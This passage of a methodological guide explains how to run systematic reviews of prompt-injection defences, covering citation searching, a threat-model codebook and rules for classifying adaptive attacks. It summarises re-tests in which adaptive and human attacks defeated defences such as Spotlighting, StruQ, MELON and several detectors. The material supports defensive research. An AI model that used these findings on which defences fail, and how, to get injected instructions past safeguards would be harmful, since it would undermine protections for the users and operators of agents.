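| *Management of quality requirements in agile and rapid software development* | 33 | 95 | 74% | Both |
| Wohlin and colleagues | 9 | 34 | 79% | Both |

Finding a high share of the included papers by following citations is good for the finished review but suggests that the original search was weak. A low share may mean that the search was thorough, or that the team followed citations within a group of papers it already knew.

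A team reviewing prompt injection needs both a database search and citation chasing. Wohlin thinks chasing may well replace the database search as the first step, but still prefers a combination of methods. Hirt and colleagues advise against citation searching alone when a review aims to be complete, because most researchers who repeated published reviews this way missed some of the included papers. Wohlin's own test does little to counter this evidence, since its 11 papers were so closely linked that any one of them led to all the others.

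### Finding later tests of a defence

Researchers who break a published defence usually cite the paper that proposed it, because they have to say what they attacked. A forward search from that paper can therefore find the attack, even if the attackers call their work a "robustness evaluation" and never use the reviewers' search terms. The defence paper's reference list can't lead to the attack, because the paper came out first. *Guidelines for the Search Strategy to Update Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020) argues more generally that a new paper on a topic ought to cite an earlier review or at least one of the studies in it.

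A team reviewing defences should therefore search forward from every defence it includes, not only from a sample. It should look up both the preprint and the published version of each, since an index may list them separately.

If 300 papers cite a defence, most will mention it once, in a list of related work. A paper that tests the defence will discuss it in the experiments and usually name it in a table of results. The team can look for these tests by reading only the passages that cite the defence, as Wohlin suggests, which is much quicker than reading 300 papers. Searching the citing papers for words like "bypass" or "adaptive" helps the team choose which to check first, but it still has to check the rest.

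A team that reaches Nasr and colleagues' re-test from any one of the 12 defences they attacked can follow its references back to the other 11. This works only if the eligibility criteria admit papers that propose no defence of their own.

A forward search can miss re-tests. Attackers may publish in a blog post that no index covers, or cite a defence's software instead of the paper. A defence posted last month may have no re-tests because nobody has had time to attack it. Reviewers should therefore write "no later test found by 1 December", for example, on the extraction form, and not that the defence has withstood attack.

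### Estimating how many papers are still missing

The overlap between two independent searches, like the overlap between two screeners, gives an estimate of how many relevant papers both missed. Suppose search A finds 70 relevant papers, search B finds 60, and 50 of these are the same. The estimate is:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (70 × 60) ÷ 50 = 84

Search B found 50 of the 70 papers that search A found, so it appears to find about 71% of what exists. If its 60 papers are 71% of the total, the total is 84. Together the searches found 70 + 60 − 50 = 80 different papers, so both probably missed about 4.

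Even if the searches are independent, chance affects the recall estimate. Search A found 50 of the 60 papers in B, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 91% for A's recall. At 72%, the total would be about 97 papers, including 17 that neither search found.

Dependence between the searches is a bigger problem. Like screeners who overlook the same difficult papers, two searches tend to miss the same papers with unusual terms, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 110 relevant papers:

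| | Relevant papers | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Unusual terms | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The two searches have the same totals as before, so the formula again gives 84. But 30 papers are missing, not 4, and all of them use unusual terms. The large overlap comes from papers that are easy to find, so it is little evidence of how many hard-to-find papers both searches missed.

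The team should therefore make the two searches as independent as it can. Chasing citations from search A's own results isn't independent, because what it finds depends on what A found. Chasing citations from a list of papers recommended by outside experts would be better. The two searches should still cover the same kinds of papers. If one covers only journals and the other only preprints, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

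After Wohlin and colleagues removed ineligible papers, the original review had 22 and their replication had 43, with 20 in common. The formula gives a total of about 47, and the two reviews together had found 45. The original reviewers had also done some citation chasing, so the searches were not fully independent and the estimate of two missing papers is probably too low. Wohlin and colleagues also list ten borderline papers that they narrowly excluded, so in this case disagreement about relevance could change the total more than the papers that neither team found.

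### Limits of citation chasing

Backward chasing cannot find the newest papers because nobody has cited them yet. Forward chasing can find them through the older papers they cite, but only once an index has processed the new papers, so a team should repeat the forward search shortly before its evidence cutoff. Requiring a minimum number of citations makes new papers even easier to miss. Ndichu and colleagues generally required preprints to have at least 10 citations by early April 2026, though they made an exception for three from 2025.

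Hirt and colleagues advise combining two citation indexes if the team has access, because a single index is unlikely to contain every citing and cited paper. Many re-tests of defences exist only as preprints, so a forward search in Scopus alone could miss them and make a broken defence look untested. Google Scholar would be a better choice for finding them, and the free tool citationchaser searches another index, Lens.org.

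Groups of researchers who cite each other cause a less obvious bias. Once a team finds one paper by such a group, following citations will probably lead to the rest, while an isolated paper can enter only through the database search. Wohlin admits that the test's start set was far from perfect, because its three papers shared an author. When the same references keep turning up, the team may have found most of the literature, or it may have found only one group's papers.

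Wohlin suggests making a table of which included papers cite which. Many blanks may mean that papers are missing, but the table won't show a separate group of papers that the team never reached. If the number of new papers doesn't fall from round to round, Wohlin recommends another search with different terms.

Over-representing one research group can also distort a review's results. If eight of twenty included papers come from one laboratory that always uses the same static attacks, the average success rate will largely reflect that laboratory's choice of attacks. The team can check for this by recording which papers share authors and recalculating the result with only one paper from each group.

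## Recording each paper's threat model

Once the team has its list of papers, it reads each one closely and fills in the extraction form, starting with a description of the attacker. Two papers on defences may both report an attack success rate of 5%, but one may have tested a fixed sentence pasted into an email, while the other gave the attacker the model's weights (its parameters) and a week of computing time.

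### The fields and their rules

The form needs a codebook that lists the allowed values for each field and the rules for choosing between them. This one would suit a review of defences against prompt injection.

| Field | Permitted values | Coding rule | Hard case and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse; more than one allowed | Code what the attacker gains in the experiment, not the dangers in the introduction | A planted email makes an agent forward the user's files: integrity and privacy |
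| Entry point | User's message, outside content, tool description, another agent's message, training data | Code the place where the attacker's text first enters the system | A stranger edits a web page that software later copies into the agent's document database: outside content |
| Access to the model | Weights, output scores, text only, none | Code the most that the attack needs from the model under test | Researchers build an attack on an open model and try it once on a closed one: none, with the open model named in a note |
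| Knowledge of the defence | Full, partial, none | Code "full" if the attacker can read the defence's prompts, code or parameters | The defence consists of extra training, and the attacker has the trained weights: full |
| Query budget | Number per goal, no limit, none | Count every call to the defended system, including failed tries | The paper gives steps instead of queries: multiply by the queries per step |
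| Computation | Hardware and hours, no limit | Copy the figures without converting between machines | The researchers allow "a large amount": no limit, with the phrase quoted |
| Success | Changed text, changed action, verified effect | Code the least that the researchers accept as a success, and copy their exact test | The agent tries to send money, but the bank refuses: changed action |

Every field also accepts "not stated", which the team must keep apart from "none". "None" records a decision by the researchers, for example that the attacker knows nothing about the defence, while "not stated" means that they did not address the question. Suppose that of 40 papers, 6 describe an attacker who knows the defence, 9 describe one who does not, and 25 do not say. Among the 15 papers that specify this, 9 (60%) assume that the attacker does not know the defence. If the team's spreadsheet turns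 the 25 blanks into "none", the figure becomes 85% (34 of 40), and the review attributes to those 25 papers an assumption that they did not state.

The four goals come from the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, for instance by planting an instruction that sends the model into a long loop. An attack on integrity makes the system do what the attacker wants instead of its proper job. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

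The form should record what the attacker knew about the defence separately from how the testers used that knowledge, because researchers use "adaptive" in different ways. Correia and colleagues call GCG, the automatic search for attack strings, an adaptive attack because it uses the target model's own gradients (calculations of how each change to the input would affect the output). Nasr and colleagues don't count GCG as adaptive when a team runs it without adjusting it to the defence, as they say most teams do. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an attacker may have all the information about a defence and make no special use of it.

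GCG also shows why the query budget matters. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a string of only 20 tokens (short pieces of text). A vendor might notice an account sending that many. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computation because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much the attack costs. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors within 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography offers. That is a good standard for judging a defence, but a developer still needs to know the cost, since few attackers would rent a cluster for a day to steal low-value data such as a mailing list.

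The values for success follow the three levels in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, the September 2026 review of attacks on agents: the attack changes the model's response, changes what the agent plans or does, or produces a harmful change that someone can verify. The level used can change the reported success rate a great deal. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist prompt injection, reports results on several attack collections. Without the defence, attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 100% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary text tasks, but only 3.4% of the time on AgentDojo, where the agent has to achieve the attacker's objective. Attacks on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, also undefended, succeeded 26.7% of the time on AgentDojo. The larger model also completed 90% of the users' own tasks there, compared with 43% for the smaller one. The smaller model's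 apparent resistance may therefore be partly incompetence, because an agent that struggles with its user's tasks will also struggle with the attacker's.

Because one paper can include several experiments, the team should fill in one form per experiment. A single form for *Meta-SecAlign* would have to combine fixed attacks with GCG, which needs access to the model's weights.

### A completed form

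StruQ is a published defence that trains a model to keep instructions separate from the data it processes. This is the form for Nasr and colleagues' later attack on StruQ.

| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity | The attacker wants the model to drop the user's task and print a fixed phrase |
| Entry point | Outside content | The attacker puts text in front of the data supplied with each task |
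| Access to the model | Text only or output scores, to be settled | An attacking model improves its attempts using "score feedback" |
| Knowledge of the defence | Full | The researchers assume that the attacker knows the system's design |
| Query budget | No limit | The threat model sets none |
| Computation | No limit | The threat model allows "a large amount" |
| Success | Changed text | The model prints the phrase instead of the correct answer |

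In the third row, "score feedback" could mean the probabilities that the target model gives to each possible next word or the scores that a judge gives to each attempt, so the coder has to look up how the attack works before choosing. In the budget rows, "no limit" describes the attacker in the threat model, and the number of queries the researchers actually used belongs in a note beside it.

The phrase in this experiment is harmless, something like "HACKED!". If the model prints it, that proves the attacker can control what the model writes, but an agent built on the same model might still refuse to move money. A reader who compares this result with one from AgentDojo can see the difference in the last row.

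StruQ's original experiments need a separate form from Nasr and colleagues' evaluation of StruQ, which kept the original goal and test of success but used their own attack. Merging the forms would hide the change of attack, which is the most important difference between the two.

The form should also have a line for attacks that the researchers exclude. *SecAlign* (2024), the earlier version of *Meta-SecAlign*, states that it cannot defend against jailbreaks or data extraction, and it leaves agents to later work. With this line, a reviewer would know not to count a successful jailbreak as a failure of SecAlign, and a developer who wanted protection against jailbreaks would know that SecAlign does not provide it.

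### Borrowing categories from NIST

If a team invents its own categories, readers cannot compare its review with others. Correia and colleagues found that none of the seven earlier surveys they compared used the NIST taxonomy or any other established framework. They adopted NIST's categories, added new ones for defences and wrote definitions where NIST had given none.

Even a careful taxonomy needs extra rules before two people can code papers with it consistently. Correia and colleagues point out that NIST's diagram of attacks places jailbreaking only under direct attacks, where the user is the attacker and the goal is misuse, but the document later lists it among the techniques for indirect injection, where a third party plants the text and the goal is to violate integrity. A coder who looked up "jailbreak" to fill in the goal could find either answer. The simplest remedy is to treat jailbreaking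 as a technique and code the attacker's goal and entry point from the experiment. If text on a web page uses a role-playing trick to make an agent send spam, the entry point is outside content and the goal is to violate integrity, whatever the researchers call the trick.

The taxonomy shifts between a narrow and a broad sense of "direct prompt injection", which also affects the coding. In the narrow sense, the user's instructions have to compete with more trusted ones, such as the developer's. Under this definition, asking a model with no developer instructions for forbidden content is a direct prompting attack but not a direct prompt injection. In the broad sense, which Correia and colleagues chose, the same request is both.

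"White-box" causes more trouble, because three of the sources that a team is likely to consult draw the line in different places.

| What the attacker has | Wang and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, but not the training data | White-box | White-box | Grey-box, between white and black |
| Output scores only | White-box | Black-box, with scores | Black-box |
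| Control over some training data | White-box | Outside their three levels | A separate capability |

Vassilev and colleagues also extend "white-box" to cover attackers who know which defences are in place, so their term combines two fields on the form. A coder should record what the attacker could see and ignore the paper's label.

The codebook should name the version of the taxonomy it uses. Vassilev and colleagues' report has a corrected PDF dated 1 April 2025, and in June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on page x, in the index of attacks.

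### How Wang and colleagues coded 37 attacks

Wang and colleagues coded each of their 37 attack papers for the entry point, the type of system attacked, the goal, the attacker's capability, and whether the malicious text is visible. They count 17 direct attacks and 20 indirect ones, which leaves none for their supply-chain category, defined as text planted in document databases or training data. Yet they describe two of the papers as poisoning training data. A rule allowing more than one entry point, or a hard case like the one about document databases above, would have prevented this.

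They also classify 9 papers as white-box and 28 as black-box. Going by the capabilities in their table, the nine appear to be three attacks that use gradients, three that use output scores, one that reads the model's attention (internal values showing which parts of the text influence it), and two that tamper with training. Only the gradient and attention attacks, four in all, look inside the finished model. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a developer against fewer attacks than the figure of nine suggests, and blocking the three that use output scores would also require withholding those scores.

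Two other codes are doubtful. Wang and colleagues code the attack's goal as integrity in 30 papers, confidentiality in 4 and availability in 2, which leaves one paper unaccounted for. They also classify the text in 27 papers as invisible, including 11 in which an automatic search or similar method disguises the attack in odd wording. People would probably notice gibberish on a web page even if they could not tell what it was for. The codebook has to specify whether "invisible" means that people cannot see the text or cannot recognise it as an attack.

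The counts are still useful. Attackers without the weights, and attackers who plant text in outside content, are common in the papers this team found, so a defence that nobody has tested against them has an obvious gap. The counts don't show how common such attackers are in the whole literature, because Wang and colleagues found the 37 papers by searching Google Scholar by hand with two short queries. They also conclude that research has moved from white-box attacks on plain models towards black-box attacks on agents. That may well be right, but the table of codes doesn't list years, so checking it means looking up the date of each paper.

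### Papers that describe threats and papers that test them

Some papers list dangers to AI agents without testing any of them. If a reviewer counts these papers together with experimental ones, a threat that is often discussed will look as if it has often been demonstrated.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* maps 32 families of threats using 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. The reviewers then selected 22 of these studies that target an agent, carry out at least one attack, describe it in enough detail and release some material, such as code or attack prompts. The experiments concentrate on manipulating the agent's prompts, memory and tools. The map also includes attacks that weaken human oversight or persist from one session to the next, but few of the 22 studies test them.

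The reviewers acknowledge that some of the other 44 studies may have included attacks without releasing anything, so it would be wrong to call them all untested. A team can avoid this problem by using one field for whether the researchers ran an attack and another for whether they published their materials.

The review's table of the 22 studies labels the attacker B in 13, W in 5, G in 3, and both B and G in one. These letters presumably stand for black-, white- and grey-box, but the caption defines only the table's other abbreviations. A letter doesn't show what the attacker knew about a defence or how many tries were allowed, and the reviewers want future tests to specify both. They also warn that several labels on one study may come from different experiments. For three of the studies, they describe one chosen experiment each, which is much easier to interpret.

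### Coding in pairs and revising the codebook

Two people should fill in the form for each paper independently, then compare answers. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review in which people extracting data alone typically had error rates from 15% to over 40%. Working in pairs reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The open science study itself used two reviewers and an expert to settle disagreements, but its researchers still had to correct about a third of the data-sharing labels they audited. They attributed this more to disagreement about definitions than to oversight. Threat model fields such as "knowledge of the defence" are at least as open to interpretation.

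Reviews should therefore report agreement for each field, using kappa or the raw counts. Suppose two coders fill in seven fields for each of 40 papers and disagree on 28 of the 280 answers. Overall agreement is 90%. But if 20 of the disagreements concern knowledge of the defence, the coders agreed on that field for only half of the papers, and the review should not draw conclusions from that field yet.

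The usual cause is a missing rule, which the team can add as follows:

1. Both coders fill in the form for about ten papers, chosen to include attacks, defences and different kinds of system.
2. They discuss each disagreement and decide whether someone misread the paper or the codebook allowed two answers.
3. If the codebook was at fault, they write a rule, add the paper as a hard case, and give the codebook a new version number and date.
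4. They recode that field in all the earlier papers, keeping the old answers.
5. They test the rule on papers that neither has coded.

The coders should fill in the attacker fields before looking at the success rates. Otherwise they may be tempted to change a rule because of its effect on the results. For example, reclassifying attacks that use output scores could make a favoured defence look much safer against ordinary users.

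### What a language model can fill in

A language model can read a full paper and draft an answer for each field. Moghaddam and Alipour treat this pre-filling as assistance, which is easier to justify than letting the model classify studies. They want the team to compare the model's answers with human ones before using the model for classification.

Measured accuracy is higher for more literal questions. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, an overview, reports about 80% overall accuracy for a single model. Accuracy is 80% to 90% for simple items such as study locations and noticeably lower for outcomes and study design. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer, it was right 94% of the time. This is better than a single model, but a review of 100 papers with seven fields each would still have about 42 wrong answers even if the models agreed on all 700.

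Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExtract*, report precision and recall above 0.8 for the entries their software extracted in a digital health review. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers. Accuracy was above 65% for most fields but below 60% for each paper's main disciplines. Identifying these takes judgement, and the two models agreed only 67% of the time. For one field, the right answer was "yes" for every paper, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. Accuracy could be misleading in the same way for the attacker's knowledge of the defence. If 90% of papers leave it out, a model that always answers "not stated" will be 90% accurate but wrong on every paper that does state it.

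Most of this evidence comes from health research, and the named models are now old. Newer ones may well do better, but the evidence is thin. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that most earlier tests used a single model, a small set of papers or a single run, and that in several the models graded their own answers. A security team therefore needs its own pilot, with human answers to compare against the model's. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, an orthopaedic study of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, shows one way to prepare them. Two medical students extracted the data independently and settled their differences, and then a more senior doctor checked the result. The study covered only eight papers, which is too few to measure accuracy on rare answers.

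On the form above, a model could reasonably pre-fill the query budget, the computation and the wording of the test for success, because researchers usually state these explicitly if they state them at all. It should return the sentence it relied on for each answer, so that software can confirm the sentence is in the paper and a person can judge whether it supports the answer. People should code the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the defence and every "not stated", since that last answer requires checking the appendices as well as the main text. Models should not write free summaries of the threat model, because they may overgeneralise. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which models' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. Such a summary could turn "resisted 200 fixed prompts" into "secure against prompt injection".

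### When researchers leave the attacker implicit

Many papers never describe the attacker, so the reviewer has to infer one from the experiment. This is sometimes safe, since an attack that computes gradients needs the weights whether or not the researchers mention it. The attacker's knowledge and query budget are harder to infer. If researchers send 200 fixed prompts to a defended model, one coder may conclude that the attacker knows nothing about the defence, while another may think the researchers used a convenient set of prompts and assumed nothing about the attacker. Likewise, an experiment that used 500 queries does not show that the attacker was limited to 500.

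Researchers may also describe one attacker and test another. For instance, they may assume an attacker who knows the defence completely, but test it with prompts written before the defence existed. The form should record both the attacker described and the attacker tested.

For each field, the team should have one box for what the researchers stated, with the sentence and its page number, and another for what the coder inferred, with the reason. The team can also write to the researchers and ask, but should label these answers separately, because researchers who have since seen their defence broken may remember a more modest threat model than the one they originally had in mind.

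A reconstructed threat model is the reviewer's interpretation, even if two coders agree on it. If 30 of 40 codes for the attacker's knowledge of the defence are inferred, a finding about what researchers assume mostly reflects how the coders read the papers. The team should report the number of inferred codes for each field and repeat any important comparison using only codes for what the papers state.

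## Recording how each defence was attacked

After the threat model, the extraction form records the attack the testers actually ran and the figures readers need to interpret its success rate.

| Field | Permitted values | Coding rule | Hard case and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Static, general method reused unchanged, tuned to this defence | Code what the testers did, whatever they call it | They ran all three types: fill in one form for each |
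| Who ran it | Authors of the defence, outside team, mixture | One shared author makes it a mixture; note any commercial interest | A researcher breaks their own earlier defence: mixture, with a note |
| Effort and stopping point | Tries per goal, people or hours, reason for stopping | Record what the testers used, not the limit in the threat model | The paper gives the median number of tries for successful attacks only: copy it, and add how many never succeeded |
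| Undefended baseline | Success rate without the defence, not reported | Accept only the same attack on the same model and tasks | The baseline is near zero: mark the comparison as uninformative |
| Cost to normal use | Tasks completed with and without the defence, false alarms, extra computation | Prefer figures from tests without an attack | The paper gives figures only under attack: record and label them |
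| Later re-test | Result, date, variant and model, or "none found by" a date | List every re-test found | The re-test used another variant of the defence: record it under that variant |

Who ran the attack matters because researchers have more to gain from breaking someone else's defence than from breaking their own. A developer is therefore more persuasive when it reports its own failures than when it reports successes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models, and reports that small changes to an attack got past many defences that had done well against the company's static set of attacks. The researchers attacked the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products, so the form should name the model as the system tested. Seven of them also worked on Nasr and colleagues'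 re-test of 12 defences, so a reviewer should not count the two papers as fully independent evidence.

A reviewer can't work out an attack success rate for a hundred tries from the rate for one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had the same independent chance, the rate for a hundred would have been about 99%. It was lower presumably because some goals are much harder than others.

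The baseline matters when a model resists an attack without a defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, so any defence tested with that attack on that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate.

### When an evaluation counts as adaptive

Because researchers use "adaptive" in different ways, coders need rules that refer to what the testers did:

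1. If the attack text existed before the testers turned to this defence, code the attack as static, however large or recent the collection is.
2. If software wrote new text for the test, look for something the testers changed because of this defence, or for feedback from the defence itself, such as whether a detector raised an alarm. If there is neither, code it as a general method reused unchanged.
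3. Code the attack as tuned only if a sentence in the paper describes the change or the feedback, and copy that sentence into the form.
4. If the testers ran several attacks, take the highest success rate as the result against an adaptive attacker, who could always fall back on the static attack.

The middle category is needed because a general attack method may not account for the defence. For example, software that searches only for text the model will obey may produce text that a detector screening the model's input would catch.

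Some cases are harder to classify:

- **GCG with its published settings, run on a model trained to resist injections.** This is a general method reused unchanged, even though it computes on the defended model.
- **One attack program run against several defences, which learns from each whether it has been blocked.** This is tuned, with the note "by feedback only", because nobody studied the individual defences.
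- **People who don't know that a defence is in place.** Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which participants could watch what the agent did and revise their attempts, but did not know that some agents had defences. This is also tuned by feedback, with "none" for knowledge of the defence.
- **Text tuned to one detector and reused on another.** This is tuned for the first detector and static for the other.

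The success of a tuned attack can also depend on what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full information. A review that reports only one of these figures should say how much the attacker knew.

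An adaptive test by a defence's own developers is better than none, but it isn't conclusive. DataSentinel reported that its detector, which relies on a secret key, missed almost no attacks, including some the paper called adaptive. Nasr and colleagues later got past the detector in every case they tried.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

Experience with image classifiers taught security researchers to distrust static tests. By 2014 they had shown that slight changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and others began to propose defences. Nasr and colleagues recount that leading conferences regularly published such defences, and that other researchers then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. They cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security",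 a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed that some defences had made gradients useless as a guide for the attacker, so the usual attacks failed although the classifier was still easy to fool.

Training classifiers on altered images had a similar history. Models trained on a fixed set of these images soon failed against new ones. Researchers got meaningful robustness only by generating fresh attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. Nasr and colleagues list other areas where defences were repeatedly proposed and then broken, including protection against poisoned training data and methods for making models forget what they have learned.

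A failed automated attack is weaker evidence that a defence works for a language model than for an image classifier, and this matters for the form. Automated methods that needed little compute broke image defences more reliably than people could, so a team could run a strong test by running the right code. With language models, people still do better. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human competitors on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded on every one. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once, but the best single participant who attempted all 29 still succeeded on 75%.

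### Twelve defences re-tested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported re-testing 12 defences with automated attacks, and most of them with human attackers too. They chose defences that work in different ways, and they checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attacks can score well without achieving the attacker's goal.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate in the re-test |
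|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training of the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | DataSentinel | Every case tested |
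| | MELON | 95% with full knowledge |

The figures for the four detectors are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's evaluation method, and two of the defences (RPO and Circuit Breakers) concern jailbreaks, so the rates in the table should not be read as a ranking. A review limited to prompt injection should therefore use only ten of this study's twelve results.

The original results had been very different. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, where the re-test found 96%. Nasr and colleagues also measured how the defences affected ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the users' tasks with no defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard, so part of PIGuard's better result may come from blocking harmless text.

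They conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which is slightly harsher than their data support. The conclusion holds for three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. They believe that allowing more queries would raise the success rate, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The form should record the 47% success rate and the 800-query limit, but not the prediction.

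A reviewer could also easily misread the percentages from the human competition. On one pair of tasks, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting probably did not make the model weaker. These rates are shares of all submissions, by people of very different skill, so they depend on who attempted which challenge and how often. The automated figures are shares of the attacker's goals.

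### Spotlighting with and without a re-test field

The entry for Spotlighting in Correia and colleagues' catalogue shows what a review loses without these fields. Spotlighting, a Microsoft defence, changes outside text before the model reads it so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three variants in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts markers at the beginning and end of the text, datamarking puts a special character between the words, and encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64.

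The tests of delimiting, datamarking and encoding used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple planted instruction. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded more than half the time. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

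Correia and colleagues' table gives a success rate of 26.3% before the defence and 1% after it. The 1% is probably the average of the two encoding results, since the catalogue averages over tasks. They also write that encoding brought the rate close to zero on some tasks. Neither statement is wrong, but the attack column reads "N/A", so readers of the table cannot tell that the figure comes from variations on a single instruction.

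Nasr and colleagues' re-test on AgentDojo gives a fuller picture:

| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting. That figure is for a model that had already been specially trained against injections, and the rate was only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly changed even the success rate of static attacks.

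With the new fields, the catalogue entry would look like this:

| Field | Existing entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 26.3% before, 1% after, on GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same, marked as the encoding variant, with separate lines for delimiting and datamarking |
| Type of attack | N/A | Static: 1,000 synthetic documents with variations on one instruction |
| Who ran it | No field | The defence's authors, at Microsoft |
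| Effort | No field | One pass through the documents; no attempt to get around the defence |
| Cost to normal use | No field; the text mentions some loss of accuracy | Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 coped with most of them |
| Later re-test | No field | Delimiting: Nasr and colleagues, October 2025, 99% on three models and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Encoding: none found by the date of the search |

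The last row separates the variants because Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as using delimiters. Hines and colleagues had advised against that version, warning that an attacker who learned the wording of the prompt could easily get around it. The re-test therefore confirms their warning but doesn't address their best result. The "near zero" and "above 95%" figures come from different variants, models and tasks, so they aren't before-and-after results for one defence.

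The existing entry could still lead developers to choose delimiting, the easiest variant to install, because of a success rate that belongs to encoding. Correia and colleagues' review covers work available up to August 2025, so they could not have included the re-test under their own rules. But their preprint is dated January 2026, and a forward citation search shortly before then could have found the re-test in time to add a note.

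### Re-tests from 2026

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a platform for running the same attacks against many defences, and used it to re-test eight of them on thirteen sets of tasks. Geng and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used two static attacks and an adaptive one that learns from the defence's reactions. These are the averages over all thirteen sets, with the small model Qwen3-4B doing the tasks:

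| Defence | Usefulness score without an attack | Success of the two static attacks | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% and 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% and 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% and 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% and 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% and 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% and 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% and 30% | 92% |
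| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% and 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% and 27% | 79% |

Geng and colleagues also ran the defences on two older collections of static attacks, where the attack success rate was 0% against both PromptGuard and PIGuard. A review based on those collections would have recommended both detectors, although the adaptive attack defeated them 92% and 79% of the time, respectively.

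Members of the study's team had earlier developed both PISanitizer and DataSentinel, so the form should say "mixture" rather than describe the study as a purely outside test. The overlap makes the result more credible here, since the attack success rate against PISanitizer rose from 11% or less to 86% in a test by its own developers. The adaptive attack was fairly modest and relied on a small model, so the 45% for DataSentinel is better read as a minimum, especially as Nasr and colleagues got past that defence every time.

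A reviewer should take figures from the results table rather than the surrounding text. The text gives success rates of 52% and 51% for the static attacks on DataFilter, but the table lists those figures as usefulness scores and gives success rates of 22% and 37%. The text also gives SecAlign++ a usefulness score of only 45% under the adaptive attack, but that average includes a score of exactly zero on all six sets of long documents. Every other defence with a score under attack has the same six zeros, even where the attack almost never succeeded, so missing measurements seem a likelier explanation than total failure. SecAlign++ averages 83% on the other seven sets. Its score of 58% without an attack is a safer measure of how the defence affects usefulness.

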